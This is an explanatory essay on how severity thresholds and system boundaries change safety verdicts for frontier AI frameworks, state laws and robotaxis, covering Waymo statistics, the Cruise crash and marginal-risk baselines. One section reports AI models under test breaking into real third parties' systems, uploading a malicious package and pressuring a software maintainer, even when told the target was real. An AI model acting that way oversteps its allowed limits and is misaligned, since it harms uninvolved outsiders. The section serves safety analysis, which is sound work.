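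The laws treat intervening actors differently depending on the crime. Harm from a weapon counts even though another person chooses to use it. But the part of the definition that deals with cyberattacks covers only what the model does without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes an attack that a hacker directs step by step, even if the attack does the same damage to a hospital's computers.

New York adds that nothing in its Act prevents a large developer from asserting that another person, entity or factor may be responsible. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see this as a way to soften liability by letting developers distinguish what they controlled from what third parties controlled. The provision doesn't change the definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer still has to assess whether terrorists could use its model, even if it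 would later assert that they were responsible.

New York sometimes uses a much lower threshold for reporting. A developer must tell the state within 72 hours of determining that even one person has died or suffered bodily injury because the developer lost control of a model or because the model's weights were stolen. But the Act may not count even fifty deaths if they resulted from people following the model's advice.

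The EU's concept of "systemic risk" is broader. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they manage this risk as the AI Act requires. One developer's framework, reproduced by the evaluation organisation METR (2025), interprets the term as any foreseeable large-scale harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition specifies no number of deaths and doesn't require them to happen in one event. But the developer concentrates on the same four categories as OpenAI's document for regulators: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Many deaths from bad medical advice could be a large-scale harm to public health without fitting any of these categories.

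### A thousand deaths or sixty

Suppose a developer can foresee that its model will kill people in two ways over the next year. It will give wrong advice about medicines, and 1,000 people will die in 1,000 unrelated events. It will also give someone expert help in making a poison gas that kills 60 people in a railway station. The various texts would treat the two roughly like this:

| Text | Size of harm | 1,000 separate deaths | 60 deaths at once |
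|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Too few | Too few |
| Anthropic's policy | Existential or globally destabilising | Too few | Too few |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe", with no figure | Unlikely, as no category fits | Unclear, perhaps "significant" |
| California and New York | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | Excluded | Counts |
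| OpenAI's document for regulators | Includes more than 50 deaths in one incident | Probably excluded | Counts |
| EU-style systemic risk | Large-scale, with no figure | Possibly, though no main category fits | Possibly |

Under the two state laws, only the 60 deaths from the gas attack count towards catastrophic risk. A developer that prevented the attack would save 60 lives and eliminate that risk as the laws define it. Halving the other 1,000 deaths would save 500 lives but leave the risk unchanged.

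Whether deaths count depends on their cause as well as their number. If the 60 people died in a shooting that the model had helped to plan, their deaths wouldn't count in California or New York, because ordinary guns aren't on the list and a human committed the crime. If the 1,000 separate deaths all came from loss of control over the model, New York's rules would require the developer to report each one, even though no single incident would have reached the catastrophic threshold.

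### Why a short list helps

A promise to hold back a product when a test goes badly can cover only a few harms. The STPA analysis of trail-recommendation software found 1,159 hazards, and no company would stop a release over every one. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

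Scattered harms also give people a chance to learn. If the first 100 deaths from bad medical advice lead the developer to correct the model, the other 900 people may live. The 60 people in the station die together, before anyone can learn from the first death, and a pandemic could be uncontrollable by the time its source is known. This is a good reason to require more evidence before release for sudden or irreversible harms, as long as someone also counts the scattered ones.

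Other rules already apply to ordinary harms. A patient can complain to a medical regulator, and a bereaved family can sue. New York's legislators say that the Act doesn't limit rights or remedies under existing law, so a death that falls outside its definition can still lead to a claim.

The average risk in the example may look acceptable even if some users face a much higher one. A thousand deaths among a billion users is a yearly risk of 1 in a million, which is where HSE's broadly acceptable region begins. If all the victims were among a million users who take the same blood-thinning drug, the risk to those users would be 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's upper limit for the public. HSE has a special criterion for accidents that could kill 50 or more people at once, but it also limits the risk to each person. The frontier frameworks have thresholds for disasters but no equivalent limit for individuals.

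### Who counts the rest?

The case for a short list depends on somebody else measuring what it leaves out, which sometimes happens. If the dangerous advice comes from software sold as a medical device, the manufacturer has to report serious incidents. But a general chatbot may have no such reporting system, and a coroner may never learn that the victim consulted a chatbot. Company disclosures don't fill the gap either. Allmendinger and colleagues found that securities filings covered the relevant type of risk in only 2% of the incidents of societal harm they examined.

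From 2028, New York will publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report wouldn't normally include deaths from bad advice, so it could list no incidents in a year when 1,000 people had died that way. The state office can also use the report to recommend changes to the Act, but it would need to learn about those deaths some other way.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the 2026 critique of frontier safety cases, raises a related problem with using the size of the harm to decide what counts as a hazard. One influential proposal defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The critique considers goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards a goal that differs from what they want. It asks whether this becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, or when someone can foresee a certain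 number of deaths.

In Guide 51, analysts identify a hazard first and then estimate how severe the harm could be. A severity threshold at the first step reverses this order, because analysts have to know how bad a harm could get before they have analysed it. They may also discard useful warnings. A model that misleads a thousand users about their medicines may have the same flaw that would later cause a disaster in a hospital or a power station, and less harm is done if analysts find the flaw through the smaller cases.

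The critique also objects that developers tend to argue for a model's safety at the end of development, by pointing to tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Safety engineers expect an argument that runs from the first design decisions to the system's retirement. They use tools such as the hazard log, a running record of hazards that can be linked to the actions meant to control them. A developer could log deaths from bad advice, estimate their number and assign someone to reduce it, without treating them as a reason to halt a release. According to the critique, frontier developers are well placed to keep such logs because they already publish tests and lists of risks. The critique gives no evidence that logs would prevent more harm in frontier AI, and it concedes that many quantitative methods from older industries may work poorly there.

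A law could instead make developers liable whenever their models do something unintended that hurts a third party. It would clearly cover an AI agent that broke into a stranger's computer while doing a task for someone else. A chatbot that answered a gunman's questions would be a less clear case, because it did what its user intended, even if its developer did not intend it. Liability would give developers a financial reason to look for harms to bystanders before release, but a death would lead to a claim only if somebody connected it to the model.

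## How much does the boundary change how safe an AI system looks?

Robotaxis are useful for measuring the effect of a boundary, because American rules require their operators to report crashes and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. That is a difference of 841 injury crashes.

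### What the 82% counts

Waymo counts a crash if it injured anyone inside or outside the robotaxi, regardless of fault. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down by 93% and those that injured cyclists by 86%, so there is no sign in these figures that risk has shifted from passengers to people on the street. A robotaxi has no driver to injure and sometimes no passengers, which must explain some of the improvement. But crashes that set off an airbag were also down by 82%, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

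Waymo's figure would look even better if it counted only the crashes its cars caused. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, someone else ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. A company that counted only the other six, but still compared them with all human injury crashes, could claim a reduction of roughly 99%.

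Waymo leaves out crashes on freeways, crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, and crashes into a Waymo that was waiting in a proper parking space for its next customer. It does this to match the human figures, which come from police records. The police don't list a car that nothing touched, and they treat a parked car as a fixed object. Waymo also excluded freeways from the human figures.

The human rate is partly an estimate, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police and Waymo raises the rate to account for them. If Waymo divides by 0.68, the unadjusted rate was about 2.6 per million miles, and using it would have given a reduction of 74%. Some adjustment is clearly right, since robotaxi companies must report every injury crash and human drivers often don't. But the 32% is a national average, and Waymo concedes that it may not fit each city.

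Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which raises the human rate across the United States from 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. This is the fair comparison. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has done no worse than either of them.

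The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own study of crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a driver. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), injury crashes were 81% lower than for human drivers, very close to Waymo's own result. The institute's main figure was a smaller reduction of 68%, because it covered every crash that a reasonable person would report to the police. In the table, the police-reportable row comes from IIHS and the other two from Waymo:

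| Crashes counted | All areas | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death, to June 2026 | 95% fewer | 94% fewer |
| Any injury, to June 2026 | 82% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Police-reportable, 2021–24 | 68% fewer | 35% fewer |

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars look either 35% or 90% better than human drivers. Some of that gap may come from the different periods the figures cover, and IIHS had to judge from short reports which crashes a person would have reported to the police. But Waymo's advantage also seems to be greater for serious crashes than for minor ones, so including minor crashes will make it look smaller.

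Robotaxis and human drivers also use different roads. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts for which parts of a city its cars use, but not for the time of day. Waymo has partly answered the objection that human drivers' cars are older on average. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, it had 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

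### What a company has to report

Both studies rely on crash reports that companies send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A company must report a crash even if its robotaxi hit nothing, as long as the robotaxi's steering, braking or other behaviour allegedly contributed to another vehicle's impact.

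The order requires a company to report a crash only if the automated system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. If a robotaxi broke down in a traffic lane and its system shut off a minute before another driver hit it, the company would not have to report the crash under this order.

Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if any vehicle involved strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle has to be towed. Other crashes go into a monthly report, in most cases only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Until the rules changed in June 2025, companies also had to report trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. A company's crash count could therefore have fallen that summer even if its cars drove no differently.

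The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but Waymo had also put many more cars on the road. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so others can calculate its crash rate. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes by the robotaxi company Cruise but couldn't calculate a rate.

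The order and Waymo's own figure treat some typical events differently:

| What happens | Report to NHTSA | Waymo's 82% |
|---|---|---|
| A motorcyclist hits a Waymo from behind and another car then kills the rider | Yes | Counts |
| A driver going round a stopped Waymo on a freeway hits a third vehicle | Yes | Left out |
| Someone runs into a parked Waymo that is waiting for a customer and gets hurt | Yes, if the injury needs hospital treatment or the damage is large enough | Left out |
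| A robotaxi blocks an ambulance | No | Left out |
| A robotaxi enters a closed lane and hits nothing | No | Left out |

The first two have happened. *Data* (2026), a newspaper report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit them and drove off. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault.

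In the second case, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025, though the car wasn't approved for freeways. According to Understanding AI, it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to get around it and collided with a pickup truck. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

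Under Waymo's stated rules, its figure should include the motorcyclist's death, though Waymo could probably have done little to prevent it, and exclude the two injuries that followed from its own car's mistake. Police records also omit human drivers who cause a crash without touching anyone, so the exclusion applies to both kinds of driver, but it is neutral only if robotaxis cause such crashes no more often than human drivers do. Understanding AI found that the mistakes Waymo's cars made almost always came from too much caution, such as stopping in the wrong place. Stopping like that is quite likely to make other people hit each other.

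### Blocked ambulances and closed lanes

The count of reports of robotaxis interfering with San Francisco's fire department rose from 55 to 74. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 came from near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with some of the city's most frequent emergency calls. Nobody has definitively linked any of the reports to an injury, but that would be hard to prove because a doctor would have to say whether a patient who died would have lived if the crew had arrived two minutes earlier.

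A bounding calculation gives some idea of how much these cases could matter. If the robotaxis drove 4 million miles in San Francisco while the fire department collected its 74 reports, there were 18.5 reports per million miles. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 6.04 fewer injury crashes per million miles there than human drivers do.

| Share of blocked responses that seriously harm a patient | Harmed per million miles | Share of the crash benefit cancelled |
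|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.19 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.85 | 31% |
| 1 in 3 | 6.17 | All of it |

One in three seems implausibly high, so obstruction probably doesn't outweigh the crashes that robotaxis prevent. But the calculation is crude. It compares reports from 2023, which also involve Cruise's cars, with Waymo's record up to 2026, and it counts a patient who dies waiting the same as a passenger with a stiff neck. It also leaves out human drivers who block ambulances, which makes robotaxis look worse than they should.

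The problem has continued beyond the early fleets. In July 2026 NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Moon (2026) reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that the agency demanded a solution. NHTSA can investigate incidents without a crash, but its reporting order doesn't require companies to report them, so the agency learns of a blocked ambulance only if someone else complains.

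In another case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways after incidents that involved no crash. On 5 November 2026 a Waymo drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026). The officers were slowing traffic because people were working on the freeway ahead, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*. In Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), the DMV calls Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

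Waymo's recall filing lists 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury, as AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports, so they add nothing to a crash count, and Waymo's figure excludes freeways anyway. The DMV reasoned much as Leveson does and treated a robotaxi in a lane where people may be working as a hazard before anyone got hurt.

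The boundary also affects how safe the ban looks. The ban protects people working on freeways, but it also moves robotaxis onto city streets, and Jacobs notes that crash rates are typically lower on highways. The extra risk to people on those streets is probably small, given Waymo's record there, but a full assessment of the ban would include it.

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the IIHS study also ignores robotaxis that park in bike lanes or pass school buses, and that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. The empty driving adds to congestion, but it can't cancel the crash benefit, because on Waymo's figures its cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced without increasing injury crashes.

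That assumes the passengers would otherwise have gone by car. Streetsblog USA cites a finding that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is about a fifth of the rate for human drivers, which suggests that a robotaxi is riskier than the bus, but its rate of serious crashes is about a twentieth, which suggests that it is safer. Neither comparison is sound, because the figures measure different things, but they show that a robotaxi's effect on safety depends on how its passengers used to travel.

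### Another driver hit her first

The best-known robotaxi crash happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 and involved a car from Cruise, General Motors' now-defunct robotaxi company. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs it from two outside reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian:

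| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman steps into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. The robotaxi predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. The robotaxi, which has her in view, carries on at about 18 mph |
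| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it. Braking at once would avoid her |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.8 | The robotaxi stops, then almost immediately sets off again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi drove on because its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and Cruise had designed it to move to a safer stopping place after a crash. It might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the car stopped because the software treated the slip as a mechanical fault.

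The verdict on the robotaxi depends on which part of this sequence an analyst examines:

| What the analysis covers | Verdict on the robotaxi |
|---|---|
| Only the event that started the chain | Not to blame, because the Nissan hit her first |
| Only malfunctions | Nothing to report, because investigators found no hardware or software failure |
| From the moment she entered its lane | Braked too late to avoid her |
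| From the moment she stepped off the kerb | Sped up towards a pedestrian and missed the danger developing in the next lane |
| From its first stop onwards | Caused the injuries from the dragging by itself |

The law firm that wrote one of the reports favoured the first answer, saying that "but for the human driver of the Nissan" the accident would not have occurred. Koopman calls this narrowly true. It is also incomplete, because the same test makes the robotaxi a cause: without it, the woman the Nissan knocked into its path would not have been dragged along the road.

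Koopman's engineering argument is that other people's mistakes are a normal part of traffic, so designers have to make a robotaxi respond reasonably to nearly all of them. Just before the woman stopped, the robotaxi predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't check whether the two might collide. Even the technical report for Cruise acknowledges that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

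A crash count is of little help here because it would be the same without the robotaxi's worst decision, which was to move again after it first stopped. Waymo's method records the worst injury in the whole sequence, so this would be one injury crash either way.

Cruise's view of the crash had a narrow boundary at first. Within seconds, the robotaxi sent remote staff in Arizona a three-second video of only the collision. They then connected to the car while it was still moving and seem to have realised almost at once what was happening. Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out separately early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer the dragging to regulators. It had to suspend its robotaxi service, lost many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. Both outside reports excluded safety engineering practices from their scope, so Koopman drew the lessons for engineers.

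### From 60% safer to no safer

A hypothetical robotaxi fleet shows how much such choices can change a single result. Suppose there would be 20 crash injuries a year if human drivers covered the fleet's miles. With the robotaxis there are 12, 8 of them in crashes the fleet caused. Three patients also suffer because a robotaxi delayed their ambulance. Five more people get hurt at the kerb without any vehicle touching them, for example when a cyclist falls while swerving around a robotaxi in a bike lane.

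| Injuries counted for the fleet | Fleet | Human drivers, crashes only | The fleet looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crashes it caused | 8 | 20 | 60% safer |
| In all its crashes | 12 | 20 | 40% safer |
| Also from obstruction | 15 | 20 | 25% safer |
| Also at the kerb | 20 | 20 | No safer |

The cars drive the same way in every row. Using real figures, the company could advertise the first result and its critics could publish the last.

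Both of those comparisons are unfair, because they count different things for the robotaxis and for human drivers. People also block ambulances and stop in bike lanes. Suppose human drivers would have caused one injury by obstruction and five at the kerb, and that they would have been at fault for 14 of their 20 crash injuries. With the same boundary on both sides, the results are much closer together:

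| Injuries counted on both sides | Fleet | Human drivers | The fleet looks | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In crashes they caused | 8 | 14 | 43% safer | 6 |
| In all their crashes | 12 | 20 | 40% safer | 8 |
| Also from obstruction | 15 | 21 | 29% safer | 6 |
| Also at the kerb | 20 | 26 | 23% safer | 6 |

The percentage drops from 40% to 29% because the robotaxis injure two more people by obstruction than human drivers would. A company that counted only crashes would claim to have prevented eight injuries when the true number was six. Including the kerbside injuries lowers the percentage further, to 23%, even though robotaxis and human drivers cause the same five and nobody is less safe. A critic could lower it still more by adding other injuries that the robotaxis don't affect. The number of injuries prevented is harder to manipulate in this way, so a company should publish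 it beside the percentage.

Using the same boundary for robotaxis and human drivers requires data on human drivers that hardly anyone collects. San Francisco's fire department reported how often robotaxis got in its way, but those reports don't show how often ordinary taxis did. A city could find out fairly cheaply by having ambulance crews log each obstruction and the type of vehicle responsible. Until then, a company that counts only crashes can say with some justification that it has nothing else to compare, although the lack of data also benefits the company.

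### Tests that reached real organisations

When AI developers test whether a model can break into computers, they usually draw the system boundary around the model and some simulated targets. They leave other people out of the analysis because the model supposedly can't reach them.

That assumption failed several times in 2026. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four incidents in which its Claude models, while being tested, broke into real systems whose owners had no part in the tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, potentially exposing anyone who installed it. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

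The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident in July. Its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real third-party software project and pressured the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access during the test, so the maintainer's safety depended largely on the model leaving outsiders alone. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

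An analysis that covers only the simulated targets would treat a successful break-in as a test score. If it also covered outsiders, the hazard might be "a model with instructions to attack can reach a computer whose owner hasn't agreed to the test". The tester controls the network connection, so this hazard falls inside the boundary even under Leveson's rule. Her worst-case assumption would also require the tester to plan for a misconfigured connection.

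Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 such tests a year and accidentally connects one in 1,000 to the internet. Ten tests a year could then reach outsiders, whereas an analysis that assumed perfect isolation would put the number at zero. If the laboratory added a second, independent barrier that failed one time in 100, the expected number would fall to one every ten years.

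## By what rule should the boundary be drawn?

A laboratory that tests hacking models should include outsiders in its hazard analysis because it controls the network connection. Most other rules lead to the same answer. Tests reached real organisations several times in 2026, so another such incident is foreseeable. The outsiders wouldn't face the attack if the laboratory didn't run the test, and they would surely ask to be included if someone consulted them. Only a severity rule might exclude them, since a break-in at one company is far below most thresholds for catastrophe.

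These are five different rules for drawing a boundary:

| Rule | A harm belongs in the analysis if |
|---|---|
| Control | The designer has some control over the conditions that lead to it |
| Foreseeability | Someone could readily predict it |
| Marginal risk | The system makes it more likely or worse than it would otherwise be |
| Severity | It is bad enough |
| Affected people's choice | The people who could suffer it want it included |

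People often combine these rules. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, finds safety frameworks most valuable for risks that are both severe and increased by a new model.

### What the system adds

Marginal risk is the difference a system makes:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk without it

The result can be negative, as it is for a robotaxi fleet that prevents more injuries than it causes.

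The idea became prominent in AI through the argument over whether companies should let anyone download their models' weights. Some researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, and others replied that the same information was already online. To make such disputes easier to settle, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* how much an open model raises the risk of deliberate misuse beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search.

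Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing whether open models make misuse worse. For scam emails, an analyst would identify the scammers and their methods, estimate how much of this fraud already happens, and list the existing defences, such as spam filters. The analyst would then look for evidence that open models increase the fraud, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

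They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for security holes, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made them much easier to produce and users could easily get round the safeguards. The first judgement dates from February 2024, long before models broke into real organisations during tests, so it would need to be reassessed for current open models.

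In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives. Even a good comparison on release day can't rule out later harm, because people can retrain the model and weaken its protections.

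*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing marginal risk as an absolute number. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline for the ambulance service is its dispatchers working without the software. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing an AI system with the process it replaces in this way. It notes that the right answers are often unavailable for both, especially where people have long assumed that the old process is safe. The service may never have checked how often its dispatchers sent the wrong crew.

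AI developers have more choice. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four possible baselines: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose two companies have models that can help with some kind of attack:

| Models available | Successful attacks per year |
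|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Only company A's | 18 |
| Only company B's | 17 |
| Both | 19 |

A's model adds eight attacks a year compared with a world that has neither model, but two compared with a world that already has B's. B can argue in the same way that its model adds only one. Together the two models add nine attacks a year, but the companies' figures total three. Neither company counts the other six, because most attackers who lost access to one model would use the other.

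Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of someone who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own failure to protect the worker made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

As of October 2025, by their count, the safety frameworks of at least six companies explicitly or implicitly allowed for some comparison with competitors. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

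The reasoning has some merit, because a strict safeguard achieves little if a terrorist can switch to another model. But as Williams and colleagues point out, this holds only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can switch easily, and gains nothing from using both. The argument fails entirely for harms that depend on how many people use a model. For example, a chatbot that gives fatal medical advice endangers its own users, no matter how bad a rival's advice is.

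### Small additions and a growing total

Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and a regulator compares every new model with what is already available. Under one rule a release may add at most one successful attack a year. Under another it may raise the existing number by at most 5%. If every developer uses its full allowance, the totals grow like this:

| | At most one more attack per release | At most 5% more per release |
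|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 a year | 10 a year |
| After one year | 50 a year | 70 a year |
| After two years | 90 a year | About 500 a year |

If a rule lets each release add a fixed percentage to the risk from existing models, the permitted increase grows with the risk, even when every release complies. This is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk.

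A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can stay under any such limit by taking smaller steps. Instead of one model that adds three attacks, it can release three successive versions that add one each. A commenter replied that the risk added by another developer can really be small. In the commenter's example, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and whichever finishes first has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but each of the three could make the same claim about itself, and together they create a risk of 89%.

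One solution is to allow no increase in risk. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. If each of forty releases adds no risk, the total risk does not rise.

Another option is to fix the baseline in time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline limited to, say, 2023's technology from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and it asks developers to state which they use. With the fixed baseline, the marginal risk of the second year's releases would include the whole rise from 10 attacks. But this baseline gets harder to estimate every year, since nobody can observe what attackers and defenders would be doing now without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates it from historical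 frequencies, past incidents and expert advice. It notes that a loss of control over AI has no such baseline, so the marginal risk in that case is the whole risk.

Marginal risk is also limited as a rule for drawing boundaries, because nobody can calculate it for a harm they haven't listed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps don't cover unknown risks. An analyst can use marginal risk to rank or remove listed harms, but needs another way to add them.

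### The ambulance software under five rules

The table applies each rule to eight ways someone could be harmed. It assumes that the software company does the analysis, that the baseline is dispatchers working alone, and that "severe" means death or permanent damage to one person's health.

| Harm | Control | Foreseeability | Marginal risk | Severity | Affected people's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
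| A caller dies because the software sends a distant crew | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| A distrustful dispatcher overrides good advice and a caller dies | Keep | Keep | Mostly drop | Keep | Keep if someone thinks of it |
| A patient treated late develops heart failure three years on | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep if someone thinks of it |
| An ambulance on a longer run breaks a cyclist's leg | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop | Keep if cyclists take part |
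| A villager dies because crews stay in town | Keep | Keep | Depends whose risk | Keep | Keep if villagers take part |
| A caller dies because there are too few crews | Drop | Keep | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| A hoax call draws a crew away and someone dies | Keep | Keep | Drop unless the software is easier to fool | Keep | Keep if someone thinks of it |
| A caller waits much longer, terrified, but recovers fully | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop | Keep |

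The foreseeability rule keeps all eight harms in the table, partly because the table can only include harms that someone has foreseen. The severity rule's result depends almost entirely on its threshold. California's threshold for catastrophic risk would exclude all eight.

Control and marginal risk can give opposite answers, as in the case of the dispatcher who overrides good advice. The dispatcher makes the same choice they would have made without the software, so the software adds almost nothing to the caller's risk. But the company could have prevented the death by reducing the number of odd recommendations the software gave beforehand. Marginal risk leaves this out because it compares the software with the old process rather than with a better design, as the control rule does. An analyst who used only marginal risk would have no reason to improve a product that is already safer than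 the old process.

The control and foreseeability rules conflict over the shortage of ambulance crews, because everyone can predict the deaths but the software company can't hire crews. The harm belongs in the ambulance service's analysis instead.

The village is another case of risk transfer. If the software prevents ten deaths a year in town and causes two in the village, the marginal risk is negative for the whole area but positive for the villagers, so the answer depends on whether the analyst calculates marginal risk separately for each group.

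Asking affected people brings in harms that engineers might neglect, but the result depends on who is invited. Cyclists have no obvious reason to attend a meeting about dispatch software. A patient with heart failure may never connect the condition with a slow ambulance three years earlier.

### The case for a narrow boundary

Analysts can now list harms quickly and for little money, but dealing with those harms still takes a lot of work. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a language model helped the analysts of the trail-recommendation software work through every loss in a few minutes for less than $2. They merged the resulting hazards into 50, found 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each hazard they considered, and pursued three hazards. At that rate, covering all 50 would mean judging 500 to 750 safeguards, and a team with that many options may spend its time on whatever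 is easiest to fix.

People who favour narrow boundaries also want it to be clear who is accountable. If the software company, the ambulance service and the city all list injuries to cyclists in their hazard analyses, each may assume that another is dealing with them. Kapoor and colleagues found this problem with open models, where nobody had established how the developer and the user should divide responsibility for safety.

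Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" now covers so much in AI that it is losing its meaning. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how words about harm expand in meaning. For example, "bullying" once meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a stronger child towards a weaker one, but people now also use it for adults who shun a colleague.

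Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering's usual definition of safety, which, like Guide 51's, concerns harm to health, property and the environment. They argue that in AI the word now also covers new kinds of harm, including discrimination, damage to democracy and threats to humanity's future, as well as milder harm, such as anxiety or low mood from social media.

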